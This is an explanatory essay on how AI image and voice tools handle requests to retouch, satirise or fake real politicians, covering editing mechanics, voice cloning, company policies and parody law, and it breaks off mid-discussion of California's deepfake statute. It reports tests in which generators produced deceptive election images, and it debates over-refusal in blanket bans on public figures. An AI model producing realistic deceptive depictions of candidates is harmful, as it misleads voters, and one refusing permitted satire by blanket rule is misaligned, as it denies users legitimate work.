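# How image and voice tools should handle requests to alter real political figures

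## What editing and voice tools can do to a politician's likeness

Generative image and voice tools produce pictures, video or speech from a short instruction in ordinary language. Many can also alter existing material. A user can upload a photograph of a senator and ask for a different suit, or supply a few seconds of the senator's speech and get back new sentences in the same voice. Either way, the senator's likeness, meaning a recognisable face, body or voice, ends up in a record of something that may never have happened. Companies that run these tools need a rule for which requests to fulfil, modify or decline. The rule has to work almost entirely without human review because of the volume of output. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), the November announcement of a new image model for ChatGPT, reported that the company's image tools were producing 4 billion pictures a week.

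Maria Keller, a fictional candidate for the Senate, gives a 90-second speech one evening in a half-empty hall. A photographer takes a picture of her at the podium with the empty seats in view, and someone records the speech. Both the photograph and the recording are accurate.

### Drawing and redrawing a picture

The simplest tools draw a picture from text alone. Many of them use diffusion. In training, a program adds random noise to captioned pictures and the model learns to remove it. To draw something new, the program gives the model pure noise and the user's text, and the model removes the noise a little at a time until a picture that fits the text remains. Other models are autoregressive, meaning they produce a picture piece by piece and predict each piece from the ones before it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the image generator added to ChatGPT in March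 2025 as autoregressive.

A model trained on enough captioned photographs of a president can draw that president from the name alone, but it cannot do this for everyone. In autumn 2025, Columbia's Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked six generators for pictures of well-known people. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reports that Grok and Meta AI attempted Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York, but neither produced an accurate likeness. Generators would probably do no better with a Senate candidate who has few published photographs, so a user who wants her face has to upload a picture of her.

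That is the job of an image editing model, which takes a picture and an instruction and returns a changed picture. Anyone used to older photo software will imagine that the program goes to the part in question and leaves the rest alone. Most current models do something else, and He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Where to Edit*, set out the design that several recent ones share. The program turns the instruction, the original picture and the picture-to-be into three sets of tokens, which are lists of numbers that each stand for a fragment of text or a patch of image. The tokens of the new picture start as noise. The model then moves them towards a finished picture according to

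$$\frac{dZ_{\text{new}}(t)}{dt} = v\big(Z_{\text{text}},\, Z_{\text{new}}(t),\, Z_{\text{original}},\, t\big)$$

where *t* marks progress through the process and *v* is the direction of change, which the model has learned to compute. Only the new picture's tokens change. The text and the original stay fixed and serve as guides. The whole output is therefore a fresh drawing, in which the model has to reproduce even the parts that the user wanted to keep, and nothing in the formula puts any patch off limits.

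Editing tools can change parts of a picture that the user didn't ask them to change. In one example from He and colleagues, Qwen-Image-Edit, an openly released model, added an object as instructed but also beautified the person in the picture. In another, it removed an object and also moved an elephant. Simon Willison, a software developer, got a similar result in March 2025 when he uploaded a selfie to ChatGPT and asked for a bear beside him. ChatGPT added the bear and the face was clearly his, Willison wrote in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, but it garbled the lettering on his T-shirt and gave him a second earbud. If a user asks only for a flag behind Keller, the tool may also smooth Keller's skin and slightly change the audience.

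At first, developers could not confine an edit to one part of an image by marking it. They could send OpenAI's gpt-image-1 an outline of the area to change, but a reply in *Mask is completely ignored in the image edit api*, a thread on the company's developer forum, explains that the outline was only guidance. The model still regenerated the whole image and copied the rest as closely as it could. A second thread, *Image editing / inpainting with a mask for gpt-image-1 replaces the entire image*, reproduces a message in which OpenAI's support staff acknowledged this as a known limitation.

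Newer models keep much more of the original. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) found the September 2026 version far better at preserving the likeness of people and pets. The advice that still accompanies the tools suggests that unwanted changes still occur. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* tells developers to write "change only X", list what must stay the same, and then check the rest of the result against the original. If part of a picture must stay identical to the pixel, the guide recommends pasting the approved edit into the original file. A method from He and colleagues does something comparable inside the model by identifying which patches the instruction concerns and anchoring the others to the source. Researchers also test models for unwanted changes. In one test from *GEditBench v2* (2026), a judging model picks which of two edits of the same picture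 better preserved everything outside the area that the instruction targets.

How the tool produces the edited image matters little for a holiday snapshot, but it determines how reliable a photograph of a political event is as evidence. If the tool pastes a retouched face into the original, the empty seats behind Keller stay as the camera recorded them. But if it returns the model's full redrawing, the model has redrawn the seats too and may have added or removed a few people.

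### Animating a still and cloning a voice

An image-to-video model starts from a still image and generates the frames that follow, usually guided by a line of text describing the action. The photograph doesn't show what happened next, so every movement is made up, however accurate the face. Even a very short clip can carry meaning. The sample animation in OpenAI's guide, of a monkey with a lantern, has nine frames and lasts 1.8 seconds, which would be long enough to show a candidate rolling her eyes at a voter.

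A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, based on recordings of them. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a system that needs three seconds of reference speech, a thirtieth of the length of Keller's speech. A speaker encoder turns the sample into a list of numbers that characterises the voice. The main model, which works much like a text chatbot, reads the new script and predicts a stream of audio tokens to match both the words and the voice, and a decoder converts the tokens into sound. If the user also supplies a transcript of the sample, the clone keeps more of the speaker's rhythm and intonation. The system covers ten languages, starts producing speech after about a tenth of a second and can generate more than ten minutes of it.

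Some video generators now produce a soundtrack together with the images. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) shows that such a generator can produce speech in a chosen voice with only one small extra layer, a comparatively short round of further training and a brief recording of the speaker. In a test with 30 speakers and 674 pairs of speaker and text, the modified generator matched the target voices more closely than five dedicated voice-cloning systems did, as measured by three speaker-recognition networks.

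The Qwen team released its speech models under a licence that lets anyone download and modify them. Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026), in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, released on similar terms the weights and code of a voice-cloning model small enough to run in real time on a laptop or smartphone. A person who runs such a model at home sends no request to any company. Refusals by commercial tools can therefore make a fake of Keller less convenient to produce and keep it off the most widely used services, but they cannot prevent it.

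### Three kinds of request, and who makes them

Cosmetic retouching changes appearance without changing what the picture conveys about the person or the event, such as taking the shine off Keller's forehead. Satire is a depiction that mocks or comments and that its audience can tell is not a record of fact, such as Keller delivering her speech from the deck of a sinking ship. A deceptive depiction is realistic and likely to make people believe that a real person said or did something they did not, such as a clone of Keller's voice promising to close a hospital when she never made that promise.

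The technical operation does not distinguish fanciful images from misleading ones. OpenAI's guide explains how to insert a person into a new scene while preserving their likeness, and the same method can put a candidate on the moon or at a rally she did not attend. The requester's identity is not a much better test, even where a tool could verify it.

Candidates want retouching and jokes at their own expense. Andrew Cuomo's first advertisement of the 2025 general election for mayor of New York showed him driving a subway train and washing skyscraper windows, in a glossy style that CJR thought any regular internet user would recognise as AI. But candidates also have motives to deceive. Keller's own campaign has more reason than anyone to fill the empty seats in her photograph, and its request might sound like routine retouching.

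An opponent may want to empty the remaining seats or forge a quotation, but much of what opponents make is open ridicule. In the same week as the Cuomo advertisement, Donald Trump posted a video mocking Democratic leaders. Critics called it racist, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, answered with videos of a cartoonishly oafish JD Vance. Newsom had signed a law against deceptive election deepfakes a year earlier. CJR thought his videos contradicted the spirit of that law, but they are hard to mistake for real footage because they are so cartoonish.

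Citizens ask for all three kinds, often to share with a few friends. Journalists might want a photograph brightened for print, an illustration for a story about deepfakes, or a sample of what a tool will produce. The Tow Center's researchers, for example, asked for realistic pictures of politicians at a protest to see which companies would supply them. If a tool made exceptions for journalists, it would have to rely on users' own claims to be journalists.

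### Why politicians are a special case

Most voters never meet the politicians they vote for. They judge them by photographs, clips and reports of what they said, so a forged record corrupts that judgement. Campaigns treat crowd size as a sign of support, for example, and in August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that a picture of a crowd of Kamala Harris's supporters was AI-generated. *‘Not the AI election’* (Tuquero, 2024) lists this among several such denials. Trump had also dismissed a genuine montage of his gaffes as AI. Realistic fakes do harm because people may believe an invented event, and because politicians can more easily deny a real one, such as by claiming that a half-empty hall was full and the photograph of it was faked.

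Free societies also protect mockery of politicians more than mockery of anyone else. Politicians ask for power over others, and ridicule is one of the oldest ways for people without power to respond. A senator has a much weaker claim than a private person to be left out of strangers' cartoons. Christina Walker, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, built a database of political deepfakes, and Tuquero reports that most of the incidents in it began as satire. Attempts to damage a reputation came second and entertainment third. The database includes only fakes that somebody noticed, so it probably undercounts successful deceptions. Still, a tool that refuses every picture of a politician is likely to block much more mockery than fraud.

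A politician's name or face in a request is therefore weak evidence about what the tool should do. It increases both the harm a deceptive picture could do and the harm of refusing a satirical one.

### From refusal in 2024 to permission in 2025

Several companies nevertheless decided which requests to refuse by checking for a politician's name in 2024, the first US presidential election year with such tools in wide public use. That January, New Hampshire voters received a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice. OpenAI already had measures in DALL·E, its image generator at the time, meant to block pictures of any public figure. Midjourney, another popular image generator, had been far more permissive. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that Midjourney produced election disinformation in 65 per cent of test runs, compared with 41 per cent across the four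 tools in the study. Days later, Midjourney blocked Biden and Trump by name.

Midjourney's block on images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump was crude. O'Brien (2024), in *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms*, reported that Associated Press journalists asked for a picture of the two men shaking hands at the beach and got a "Banned Prompt Detected" warning, then an abuse alert when they tried again. Users had been making pictures of Biden eating ice cream the week before. David Holz, Midjourney's chief executive, told users that he did not want to spend his time policing political speech, which partly explains the choice, since a list of banned names takes little effort to run. He also predicted that determined forgers would move to other software that they could tune to a specific person.

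By the end of the campaign, OpenAI and Meta each said their tools had rejected hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates. The expected flood of AI deception never came, and Daniel Schiff told Tuquero that the precautions deserved some of the credit. That is hard to check, and other experts in the same article pointed out that old methods, such as misleading edits of real footage, worked well enough that nobody needed AI.

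On 25 March 2025, with the new image generator in ChatGPT, OpenAI stopped blocking adult public figures as a class. It instead applied the safeguards it used for edits of uploaded photographs of people, including limits on violent, hateful and erotic material, and let public figures opt out. It cited satirical and political speech among its reasons. Jang (2025), writing as OpenAI's head of model behaviour, defended the change at greater length in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. Jang argued that broad restrictions always feel safest to the people who write them, because they can picture the worst misuse but seldom count the jokes and ideas that a refusal prevents. Jang also thought that blanket caution could itself give offence, as when earlier models declined to make a person in a picture look heavier, which implied that being heavy was an insult. Jang was less certain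 about public figures, and conceded that the lines blur between news, satire and the interests of the person pictured. The opt-out list does not resolve this difficulty, since a politician can use it to block fair mockery as easily as forgery.

Other companies also loosened their restrictions, at different speeds. When the Tow Center asked for images of fifteen public figures at a protest, Grok allowed all of them, Meta AI declined only Taylor Swift, and ChatGPT allowed about half. Google's Gemini, until then among the strictest, had begun to produce realistic images of Trump and Biden that same month. Sora, OpenAI's video app, showed only people who had opted in. These results don't show whether any of the tools could distinguish a satirical protest scene from a deceptive one.

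AI-generated images have become more convincing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) acknowledges that the model's greater realism could, without safeguards, allow more persuasive political deepfakes, which the company's policies forbid. In October, days before the midterm elections, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new generator had produced images conveying false claims about candidates in 80 per cent of tests.

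## Retouching: which edits leave a photograph's meaning unchanged

The photograph of Keller at the podium shows viewers things about her, such as her rough age and mood, and about the evening, such as how many people came. An edit leaves the photograph's meaning unchanged if someone who saw only the new version would form the same beliefs about both. Common requests can be roughly ranked by how much they would change those beliefs.

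| Edit to the Keller photograph | Beliefs about Keller | Beliefs about the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Brighten it, correct the colour, crop the edges | Same | Same, unless the edit hides the seats |
| Remove a pimple or the shine on her forehead | Same | Same |
| Make her younger, thinner, or lighter- or darker-skinned | Change with the size of the edit | Same |
| Turn a neutral expression into a grin or tears | Change | Change, because she seems to react in a way she did not |
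| Fill the empty seats | Change, because she seems more popular | Change |
| Add a person or an object | Usually change | Change |

If the tool changes Keller's age, weight or skin tone in the photograph, viewers start to form different beliefs about her, and if it changes her expression, they usually start to form different beliefs about the evening too.

The exception at the top of the table matters because a plain crop to head and shoulders removes the empty seats as completely as any AI tool could, but the cropped picture shows nothing false. Viewers know that photographs have edges, and a tight portrait gives them no information about turnout. If the campaign then captions it "a packed hall", the lie is in the caption, which the cropping tool has no access to.

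### What news photographers may change

News organisations were arguing over these edits long before image editing models existed, and their written rules are stricter than most people would guess. *Telling the Story*, the Associated Press's account of its standards, allows cropping, conversion to grayscale, normal toning, local lightening and darkening, and the removal of dust and scratches, but only as far as accurate reproduction requires. Photographers may not blur a background or darken it until it disappears, which would rule out hiding Keller's empty seats in shadow. They may not even correct red eye, although doing so would bring the picture closer to how the person looked. Barrett's *Standards around generative AI* extends the rule to new tools by barring AP staff from using generative AI to add or remove any element of a photo.

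AP enforces this even when the change seems harmless. In 2014 it cut ties with Narciso Contreras, a freelance photographer who had been part of a Pulitzer-winning team, for removing a colleague's video camera from the corner of a photo of a Syrian opposition fighter. Poynter (2014) quoted a description of the edit as "seemingly benign".

*What counts as manipulation*, World Press Photo's guide to its 2026 international photojournalism contest, forbids removing physical marks from the body and enhancing body size. The same rules apply to portraits. The organisers exclude any picture in which the entrant has added, moved, distorted or removed people or objects. If the entrant has changed colour or contrast too much, a jury decides whether the change was significant.

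The US National Press Photographers Association (NPPA) has similar rules for its own contest. Entrants may not add, move or remove anything, turn a grey sky blue, extend the edges of the frame, or clone except to remove dust spots. The NPPA's general code of ethics restricts edits by their effect on the viewer instead of by type, barring journalists from manipulating images in any way that "can mislead viewers or misrepresent subjects".

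An image tool should follow the code's approach. Under the contest rules or AP's, it would have to refuse to remove a pimple, which would be unreasonable for a campaign leaflet or a profile picture. A flat ban suits news agencies because they are vouching for a record, and it saves their readers from wondering which changes an editor thought harmless. Most people who ask for retouching are not vouching for anything, but the tool rarely knows whether a picture will end up on a leaflet or a front page.

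AP also allows an edit that suits campaign material. Its designers may cut a person out of a photograph and place the figure on a neutral background, provided that the result is clearly a graphic and could not pass for a photograph. An image of Keller on a plain blue background with her name underneath implies nothing about the hall she was in, unlike one that places her in front of a different, fuller hall.

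Edits to the recording of her speech can be ranked in roughly the same order. Removing the hum of the hall's loudspeakers is like brightening the photograph, while cutting the word "not" from a sentence is more like filling the seats. AP lets staff adjust volume and reduce noise but forbids editing within a newsmaker's soundbite.

### From her skin to her conduct

Removing a pimple is harmless because it would be gone within a week and nobody judges a candidate by it. The same tool can also remove a scar, which is a lasting part of how a candidate looks, or a bruise or bandage, which suggests that something happened to her. A request to "clean up her face" could cover all of these, but only removing the pimple is clearly cosmetic.

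Whether an edit to someone's apparent age or weight changes a photograph's meaning depends on how large the edit is. One test is whether a voter who had seen only the edited picture would be surprised on meeting Keller the next day. Softening the shadows under her eyes would pass, since make-up and better lighting can do the same, but making her look fifteen years younger would not.

*Right-wing candidate used fake AI portraits in council campaign* (Williams, 2026) describes a possible real example. A candidate in a Melbourne council by-election used campaign portraits that did not resemble earlier photographs of her. Detection software rated the portraits 96 to 99 per cent likely to be AI-generated or AI-edited, and rated an Instagram photograph from 2024 at 1 per cent. Such software makes mistakes, so the mismatch with the older pictures is probably better evidence. The state's electoral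 commission told Williams that it does not regulate how candidates portray themselves.

Changing a person's expression does alter a news photograph's meaning, because the face is evidence of what that person did. In January 2026 the US Homeland Security Secretary, Kristi Noem, posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer who had helped lead a protest at a Minnesota church. Armstrong's expression was neutral. About half an hour later the White House posted the same picture with tears running down her face. CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* quotes the forensics expert Hany Farid, who thought the edit was probably done with AI, and Armstrong's lawyer, who said it showed her behaving in a way she had not and could prejudice potential jurors. A White House spokesman called the picture a meme. The edit changed only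 a small part of the picture, and it was so misleading because the place, the people and the arrest were all real, so a viewer who trusted the rest had no reason to doubt the tears.

The NPPA condemned the post in a statement reprinted in PetaPixel's *NPPA ‘Emphatically Opposes’ White House’s Manipulation of Journalistic Images* (2026). In it, the NPPA objects to edits that alter what happened in a scene, misrepresent its context or leave viewers with a false idea of it. Adding a slight smile to a studio portrait of Keller does none of these things, but adding the same smile to a photograph of her at a funeral would do all three.

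Filling the empty seats doesn't alter Keller herself, so a tool that protects only her likeness would miss the edit that most changes what the photograph shows about her campaign. Candidates seem to want this kind of picture. In February 2026 Jasmine Crockett, then running in the Democratic primary for a Texas Senate seat, released an advertisement that ended with her standing among dozens of supporters. The Texas Tribune asked Google's chatbot Gemini about the closing image, and Gemini identified it as made with Google's AI. In its reply, the campaign praised the advertisement's craft but did not say whether it had used AI. The image was not presented as a record of a particular rally, so it was less deceptive than a doctored photograph of Keller's hall would be, but it still drew criticism.

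Adding or swapping people can make a picture false even if the politician's face is accurate, because it changes who was there and often what the politician seems to stand for. In April 2026 Sarah Pochin, a British MP for the anti-immigration party Reform UK, posted a photograph of herself with local campaigners who appeared to be white. Within hours someone was circulating a version in which the campaigners appeared to be Asian. Full Fact's *Fake AI-edited image of Reform UK MP Sarah Pochin circulates online* found a hidden Google watermark in the altered version and nonsense text on the leaflets. In 2024 a radio host used AI to produce pictures of Donald Trump among smiling Black voters, according to AARP's *8 Things to Know About Election Disinformation in the Age of AI*.

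### Do looks change votes?

A tool can't ignore edits to a politician's age, weight or skin, because appearance seems to affect voters. In *Inferences of Competence from Faces Predict Election Outcomes*, Todorov and colleagues (2005) showed people photographs of the two main candidates in US congressional races and asked which looked more competent. The researchers discarded answers from anyone who recognised a face. The candidate who looked more competent had won 71.6 per cent of the Senate races and 66.8 per cent of the House races, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. People could make the judgement after seeing the faces for one second.

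In *Predicting Elections: Child's Play!*, Antonakis and Dalgas (2009) got much the same result. They asked Swiss children to choose a captain for an imaginary boat trip from pairs of candidates in French parliamentary run-offs, and the children picked the winner about 71 per cent of the time.

These studies compared different people and neither edited anyone's photograph, so their results may reflect parties putting their more impressive-looking candidates into the seats they expect to win. Ahler and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem in *Face Value?* by randomly giving some voters ballots with photographs of the candidates and others ballots without, just before real elections. The photographs raised the vote for candidates with an advantage in looks. In general elections the effect appeared among voters who knew little about politics, and in primaries it appeared among well-informed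 voters too. Rodrigo Praino, a political scientist whom Williams interviewed about the Melbourne by-election, also said that attractiveness counts most where voters know little about the candidates. Retouching is therefore likely to matter more for a council candidate than for a president.

Research on skin tone comes closer to the edits a tool makes. Caruso and colleagues (2009), in *Political Partisanship Influences Perception of Biracial Candidates' Skin Tone*, showed people photographs of a candidate, some of which they had lightened or darkened, and asked how well each represented him. People who shared the candidate's politics were more likely to choose the lightened versions as representative. With photographs of Barack Obama, those who thought the lightened versions more representative were also more likely to report voting for him. This is better evidence that political loyalty affects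 how people see skin than that lightening a photograph wins votes, though people sometimes cite it as proof of the latter.

In *Bias in the Flesh*, Messing and colleagues (2016) measured Obama's complexion in advertisements from the 2008 presidential campaign and found darker images more often in negative advertisements, especially those linking him to crime. They then randomly showed people a lighter or a darker picture of Obama, and the subtle darkening was enough to bring negative racial stereotypes to mind. The experiment didn't measure how people voted, but its result is reason enough to keep skin tone out of routine retouching. It also complicates the most innocent request in the table, since changing the exposure changes skin tone too. Brightening the whole dim hall treats everyone in it alike, whereas darkening one politician's face while the background stays the same singles that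 person out. The digital-rights group EFF noted that the White House's version of the Armstrong photograph had darkened her skin as well as adding the tears.

### Why "enhance" invents detail

Requests to enhance, sharpen or restore a picture sound as neutral as requests to brighten it. They are different because a blurred picture does not contain the missing detail. Suppose a website has shrunk a photograph so that each pixel now holds the average of a block of sixteen:

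$$y = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} x_i$$

The small picture supplies *y*, and the tool must work out all sixteen values of *x*. A huge number of combinations have the same average. Neighbouring pixels narrow the choice a little, and the model fills in the rest with whatever looks likely given the pictures it trained on. The output is sharp because the model has drawn something sharp there, such as a typical eyebrow or line of newsprint. "Restoring" a torn or faded photograph works the same way, except that the gaps are larger.

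In September 2025, during a weekend of rumours about Donald Trump's health, a press photographer took a grainy picture of him leaving the White House. A user of X ran a close-up through an AI upscaler, a program that enlarges pictures, then asked in a post what was happening above the president's right brow. The post reached 4.2 million people. PetaPixel's *Trump Photo Shows the Perils of AI Upscaling Tools* (2025) quotes the BBC journalist Shayan Sardarizadeh, who pointed out that the upscaler had also mangled the flag and the letters "USA" on Trump's hat. People knew what the flag and letters should look like, but they had no such reference for the forehead, so many of them took the distortion for a symptom.

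Enhancement can also discredit a genuine picture. In July 2026 the office of Senator Mitch McConnell, who had been out of public view for weeks after going to hospital, released a photograph of him holding a newspaper. An X user posted a crisp close-up in which the newsprint was gibberish, which made the whole photograph look fake. Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Garbled Newspaper Text Does NOT Appear*, found that an AI tool had created the gibberish while trying to make the text clear. The version that reporters had shared measured 713 by 660 pixels, far too few to show readable newsprint in a corner of the scene, and ordinary enlargement only made the blurs bigger. The newspaper's layout matched that day's *Washington Post* sports section.

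AI enhancement also distorted images of Alex Pretti, a nurse whom immigration agents shot and killed in Minneapolis in January 2026. Senator Dick Durbin displayed an enhanced frame of the shooting on the Senate floor in which one agent had no head, and his staff learned only afterwards that someone had altered it. AFP's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026) reports that the image also led some people to claim Pretti had been holding a weapon, when verified footage showed a phone. The news channel MS NOW aired an enhanced copy of Pretti's official portrait that it had found online. PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026) compared it with the original and found broader shoulders, tanner skin and a less pronounced nose. A tool asked for a clearer portrait can therefore also change how the person's body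 and skin look, which a careful rule would treat as a separate request.

People who use these tools often don't think of the result as altered. Olivia Reingold, a reporter for *The Free Press*, attended the election-night event of Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's new senator-elect, in November 2026 and posted a photograph of a guest's designer bag and shoes. Others noticed details that the real products don't have. Reingold replied that she had used ChatGPT to "brighten and sharpen" the picture and that "the observation holds", according to The A.V. Club's *Free Press journalist unashamedly admits she "sharpened" anti-El-Sayed photo with ChatGPT*. She may be right about the brands, but the picture was her evidence for them, and nobody could use the edited version to check.

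Politicians have also cast doubt on their own genuine photographs by editing them for harmless reasons. In April 2026 the Scottish National Party and Scotland's First Minister, John Swinney, shared a photograph with garbled placards and supporters whose bodies merged into each other. The party told Full Fact (*SNP edited image sows confusion online*) that the people were real and that it had edited the picture quickly "to enhance the billboard image", which bright sunlight had obscured. It did not say whether it had used AI. In November 2026 the California congressman Ro Khanna posted a picture of himself watching football with his father, and viewers spotted warped lettering and family photographs. Khanna said he had used AI to obscure relatives' faces in the background, but Political Wire's *Ro Khanna’s Game-Day Photo Raises AI Questions* (2026) reports that this only increased doubts about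 the rest of the image.

A tool could avoid much of this by choosing a different method. Brightening adjusts existing pixels, and an ordinary blur would have hidden Khanna's relatives without redrawing the room. World Press Photo makes the same distinction. It permits limited use of AI-assisted noise reduction and automatic adjustments of levels and contrast, but bans enlarging tools such as Adobe Super Resolution and Topaz Photo AI because they introduce new information. An assistant asked to make a photograph of a political event clearer could therefore apply the ordinary adjustments first and explain that any sharper version would be a guess.

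### Can flattery hide something voters need to know?

Voters have a fair interest in knowing whether a senator is seriously ill or visibly failing, and a flattering edit could hide either. AARP lists making an older candidate look younger among the uses of cheaply edited fakes. On this view, no retouching of a politician's face counts as harmless, and a tool should not do it.

Mitch McConnell's office released the photograph of him amid speculation about his condition, so his appearance was the point of the picture. McCullough (2026), in *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, reports that several forensics experts found no evidence of AI generation. Suppose, though, that his staff had asked a tool to add some colour to his cheeks and remove a hospital wristband. Neither small edit would matter on a Christmas card, but in that photograph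 they would have misled the public about his appearance. The objection is right about cases like this, and such edits don't meet the definition of cosmetic retouching, however small they are, because they change what the picture conveys about the person.

A tool need not refuse to take the shine off a politician's forehead. Make-up, flattering lighting and choosing the best of two hundred frames also improve how a candidate looks, and voters expect them in a campaign portrait. A candidate who wants to look ten years younger can use a ten-year-old photograph. A ban on retouching would therefore prevent very little concealment, and tools would have to turn away many people who only want to look presentable.

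The candidate's consent doesn't settle the matter either. Keller can consent to an edited picture of herself, but she can't waive the voters' interest in knowing whether she is well. So the tool has to check what the edit removes. Bandages, drips, walking frames and hospital wristbands are visible in the picture, and the purpose of a request to "make him look healthy" is explicit, so a tool can treat these cases differently from a request for smoother skin. It will still miss a politician who hides an illness by asking only for warmer colour.

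## Satire and parody: what shows viewers that a depiction is not a record

Satire usually changes a picture far more than retouching does, but it can do so without misleading anyone. The image of Keller on the sinking ship is false in almost every detail, yet viewers know at once that it is a joke. The cues that tell them may be part of the depiction, such as an impossible scene or a drawn style, or may accompany it, such as a label or the name of an account known for jokes. People who copy, crop and repost a joke can remove any of these cues, and what remains may pass as real.

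### How a joke loses its cues

Suppose a comedian makes a 20-second video for an account called Keller Overboard. In it, Keller stands at her podium on a ship's tilting deck, and a clone of her voice says, "Everything is fine. I will close the hospital and spend the money on lifeboats." The post's title includes the word "parody".

The impossible scene is the main sign that the video is not a record, because viewers can't miss it and it needs no explanation. But someone can crop the frame to Keller's face and stop the sound after "hospital", which leaves a few seconds of a candidate promising to close a hospital. An impossible scene also works only if viewers know it is impossible. Most viewers know that Andrew Cuomo doesn't wash skyscraper windows, but a video of Keller opening a factory that shut last year would be an obvious joke only to people who had heard about the factory.

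A drawn style survives cropping much better, since any piece of a cartoon still looks like a cartoon. But it doesn't show listeners that the voice is fake. If the comedian had drawn Keller but kept the realistic voice clone, a listener could post the audio alone as a leaked recording. An image editing model can also turn a drawing into something close to a photograph.

Labels are the easiest cue to lose. A title is part of the web page, so it is lost when someone downloads the video and uploads it elsewhere. Cropping removes a caption in the corner, and shortening the clip removes a spoken disclaimer at the end.

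The account matters because regular followers of Keller Overboard expect jokes from it. A voter who gets the video from an uncle in a family group chat sees the uncle's name instead. If a county councillor reposts it, people see the joke under the name of someone who normally posts real news.

A tool controls only the picture or sound it returns. It can keep the ship visible behind Keller's face in every frame, but it can't ensure that the title or the account stays attached to the file.

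### The Kohls parody of Kamala Harris

The best-known case of a parody losing the cues that marked it as one began on 26 July 2024, when Christopher Kohls posted a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, then running for president. Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", had about 80,000 followers on X and 360,000 subscribers on YouTube. The video had "PARODY" in its title and used an AI-generated imitation of Harris's voice. In it, the imitated Harris called herself "the ultimate diversity hire" and described four years of learning from "the ultimate deep state puppet", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024).

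Kohls's lawyers quote more of the script in a later court filing, *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (Schulman, Bednarz and colleagues, 2026). The imitation of Harris also says that anyone who criticises her is sexist and racist, that she discusses insignificant things as if they were significant, and that her work on the causes of the border crisis was catastrophic.

Elon Musk, who owns X, shared the video the same day without saying that it was a parody, and his post drew more than 100 million views. Mary Franson, a Minnesota state legislator, shared Musk's post, also without a label. Senator Amy Klobuchar complained that the video broke X's rules, and fact-checkers rated it "not real". On 28 July Gavin Newsom wrote that manipulating a voice in an advertisement like this should be illegal. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) recounts that Musk defended parody as legal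 in America, citing an invented professor with a rude name. Newsom signed two bills on election deepfakes on 17 September, and the institute sued on Kohls's behalf within minutes.

Musk reposted the video without the label or any link to Kohls's reputation. Because it looked like a campaign advertisement and the voice was realistic, viewers could then recognize it as parody only from what the voice said. That was probably enough for most people who heard the whole thing, since no candidate calls herself a diversity hire. But someone who heard only the sentence about the border could have taken it for a damaging admission.

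Nobody measured how many viewers believed the video. The complaints from Newsom and Klobuchar are weak evidence that viewers did, because they suggest only that the two politicians expected it to mislead people.

### How often people take satire for fact

Researchers know more about written satire. *Too Many People Think Satirical News Is Real* (Garrett, Bond and Poulsen, 2019) describes repeated surveys of more than 800 Americans about false political stories spreading on social media. For eight of the 23 stories from The Babylon Bee, a conservative satirical site, at least 15 per cent of Republicans were confident that the story was true. The nine stories from The Onion fooled Democrats more often than Republicans. Almost one in eight Democrats was certain that Trump adviser Kellyanne Conway had questioned the rule of law, a claim The Onion had made as a joke.

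The surveys presented each story as a plain statement, without the site's name or comic style, so they measured what people believe without those cues. Some respondents may have guessed that a plausible claim was true. Readers of the original articles presumably made fewer mistakes.

Labels seem to help while they stay attached. In *Flagging Facebook Falsehoods* (2019), Garrett and Poulsen showed people inaccurate political posts with different warnings, in two experiments with 218 and 299 participants. A warning that the publisher called itself a source of humour reduced belief in the posts and willingness to share them, especially among people inclined to believe them. Warnings that fact-checkers or other users disputed a post had no clear benefit. One likely reason is that readers don't take a humour label as an accusation that they fell for a lie.

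People can also recognise a joke and still misread its point. LaMarre and colleagues (2009), in *The Irony of Satire*, showed 332 people a clip of Stephen Colbert, a liberal comedian who played a conservative television host. Conservatives found him as funny as liberals did, but were more likely to think he was only pretending to joke and meant what he said. An image or voice tool does not need to prevent this kind of mistake, because it concerns a comedian's opinions rather than whether an event took place.

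### Parody in the US courts

In 1983 *Hustler*, a pornographic magazine, printed a fake liqueur advertisement in which the television preacher Jerry Falwell described having sex with his mother in an outhouse. The page carried a small-print warning not to take it seriously. A jury found that nobody could reasonably read it as fact, so Falwell lost his libel claim, but it awarded him damages for emotional distress. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988) the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. It held that public figures can't recover damages for the distress a parody causes unless it contains a false statement of fact, made by someone who knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The justices feared that juries would otherwise punish opinions they disliked, and they pointed to a long tradition of harsh cartoons, including an early one of George Washington as an ass.

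*Hustler* protects very cruel parody, but nobody believed the parody in that case. The recent cases about state election-deepfake laws concern parody that some people might believe.

**California.** AB 2839, one of the bills Newsom signed, prohibited people from knowingly and maliciously spreading realistic altered media that was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It applied from 120 days before an election, and almost anyone who received the material could sue. Parody was exempt only if it carried a label throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text on screen, and a label that size would have filled the frame of Kohls's video.

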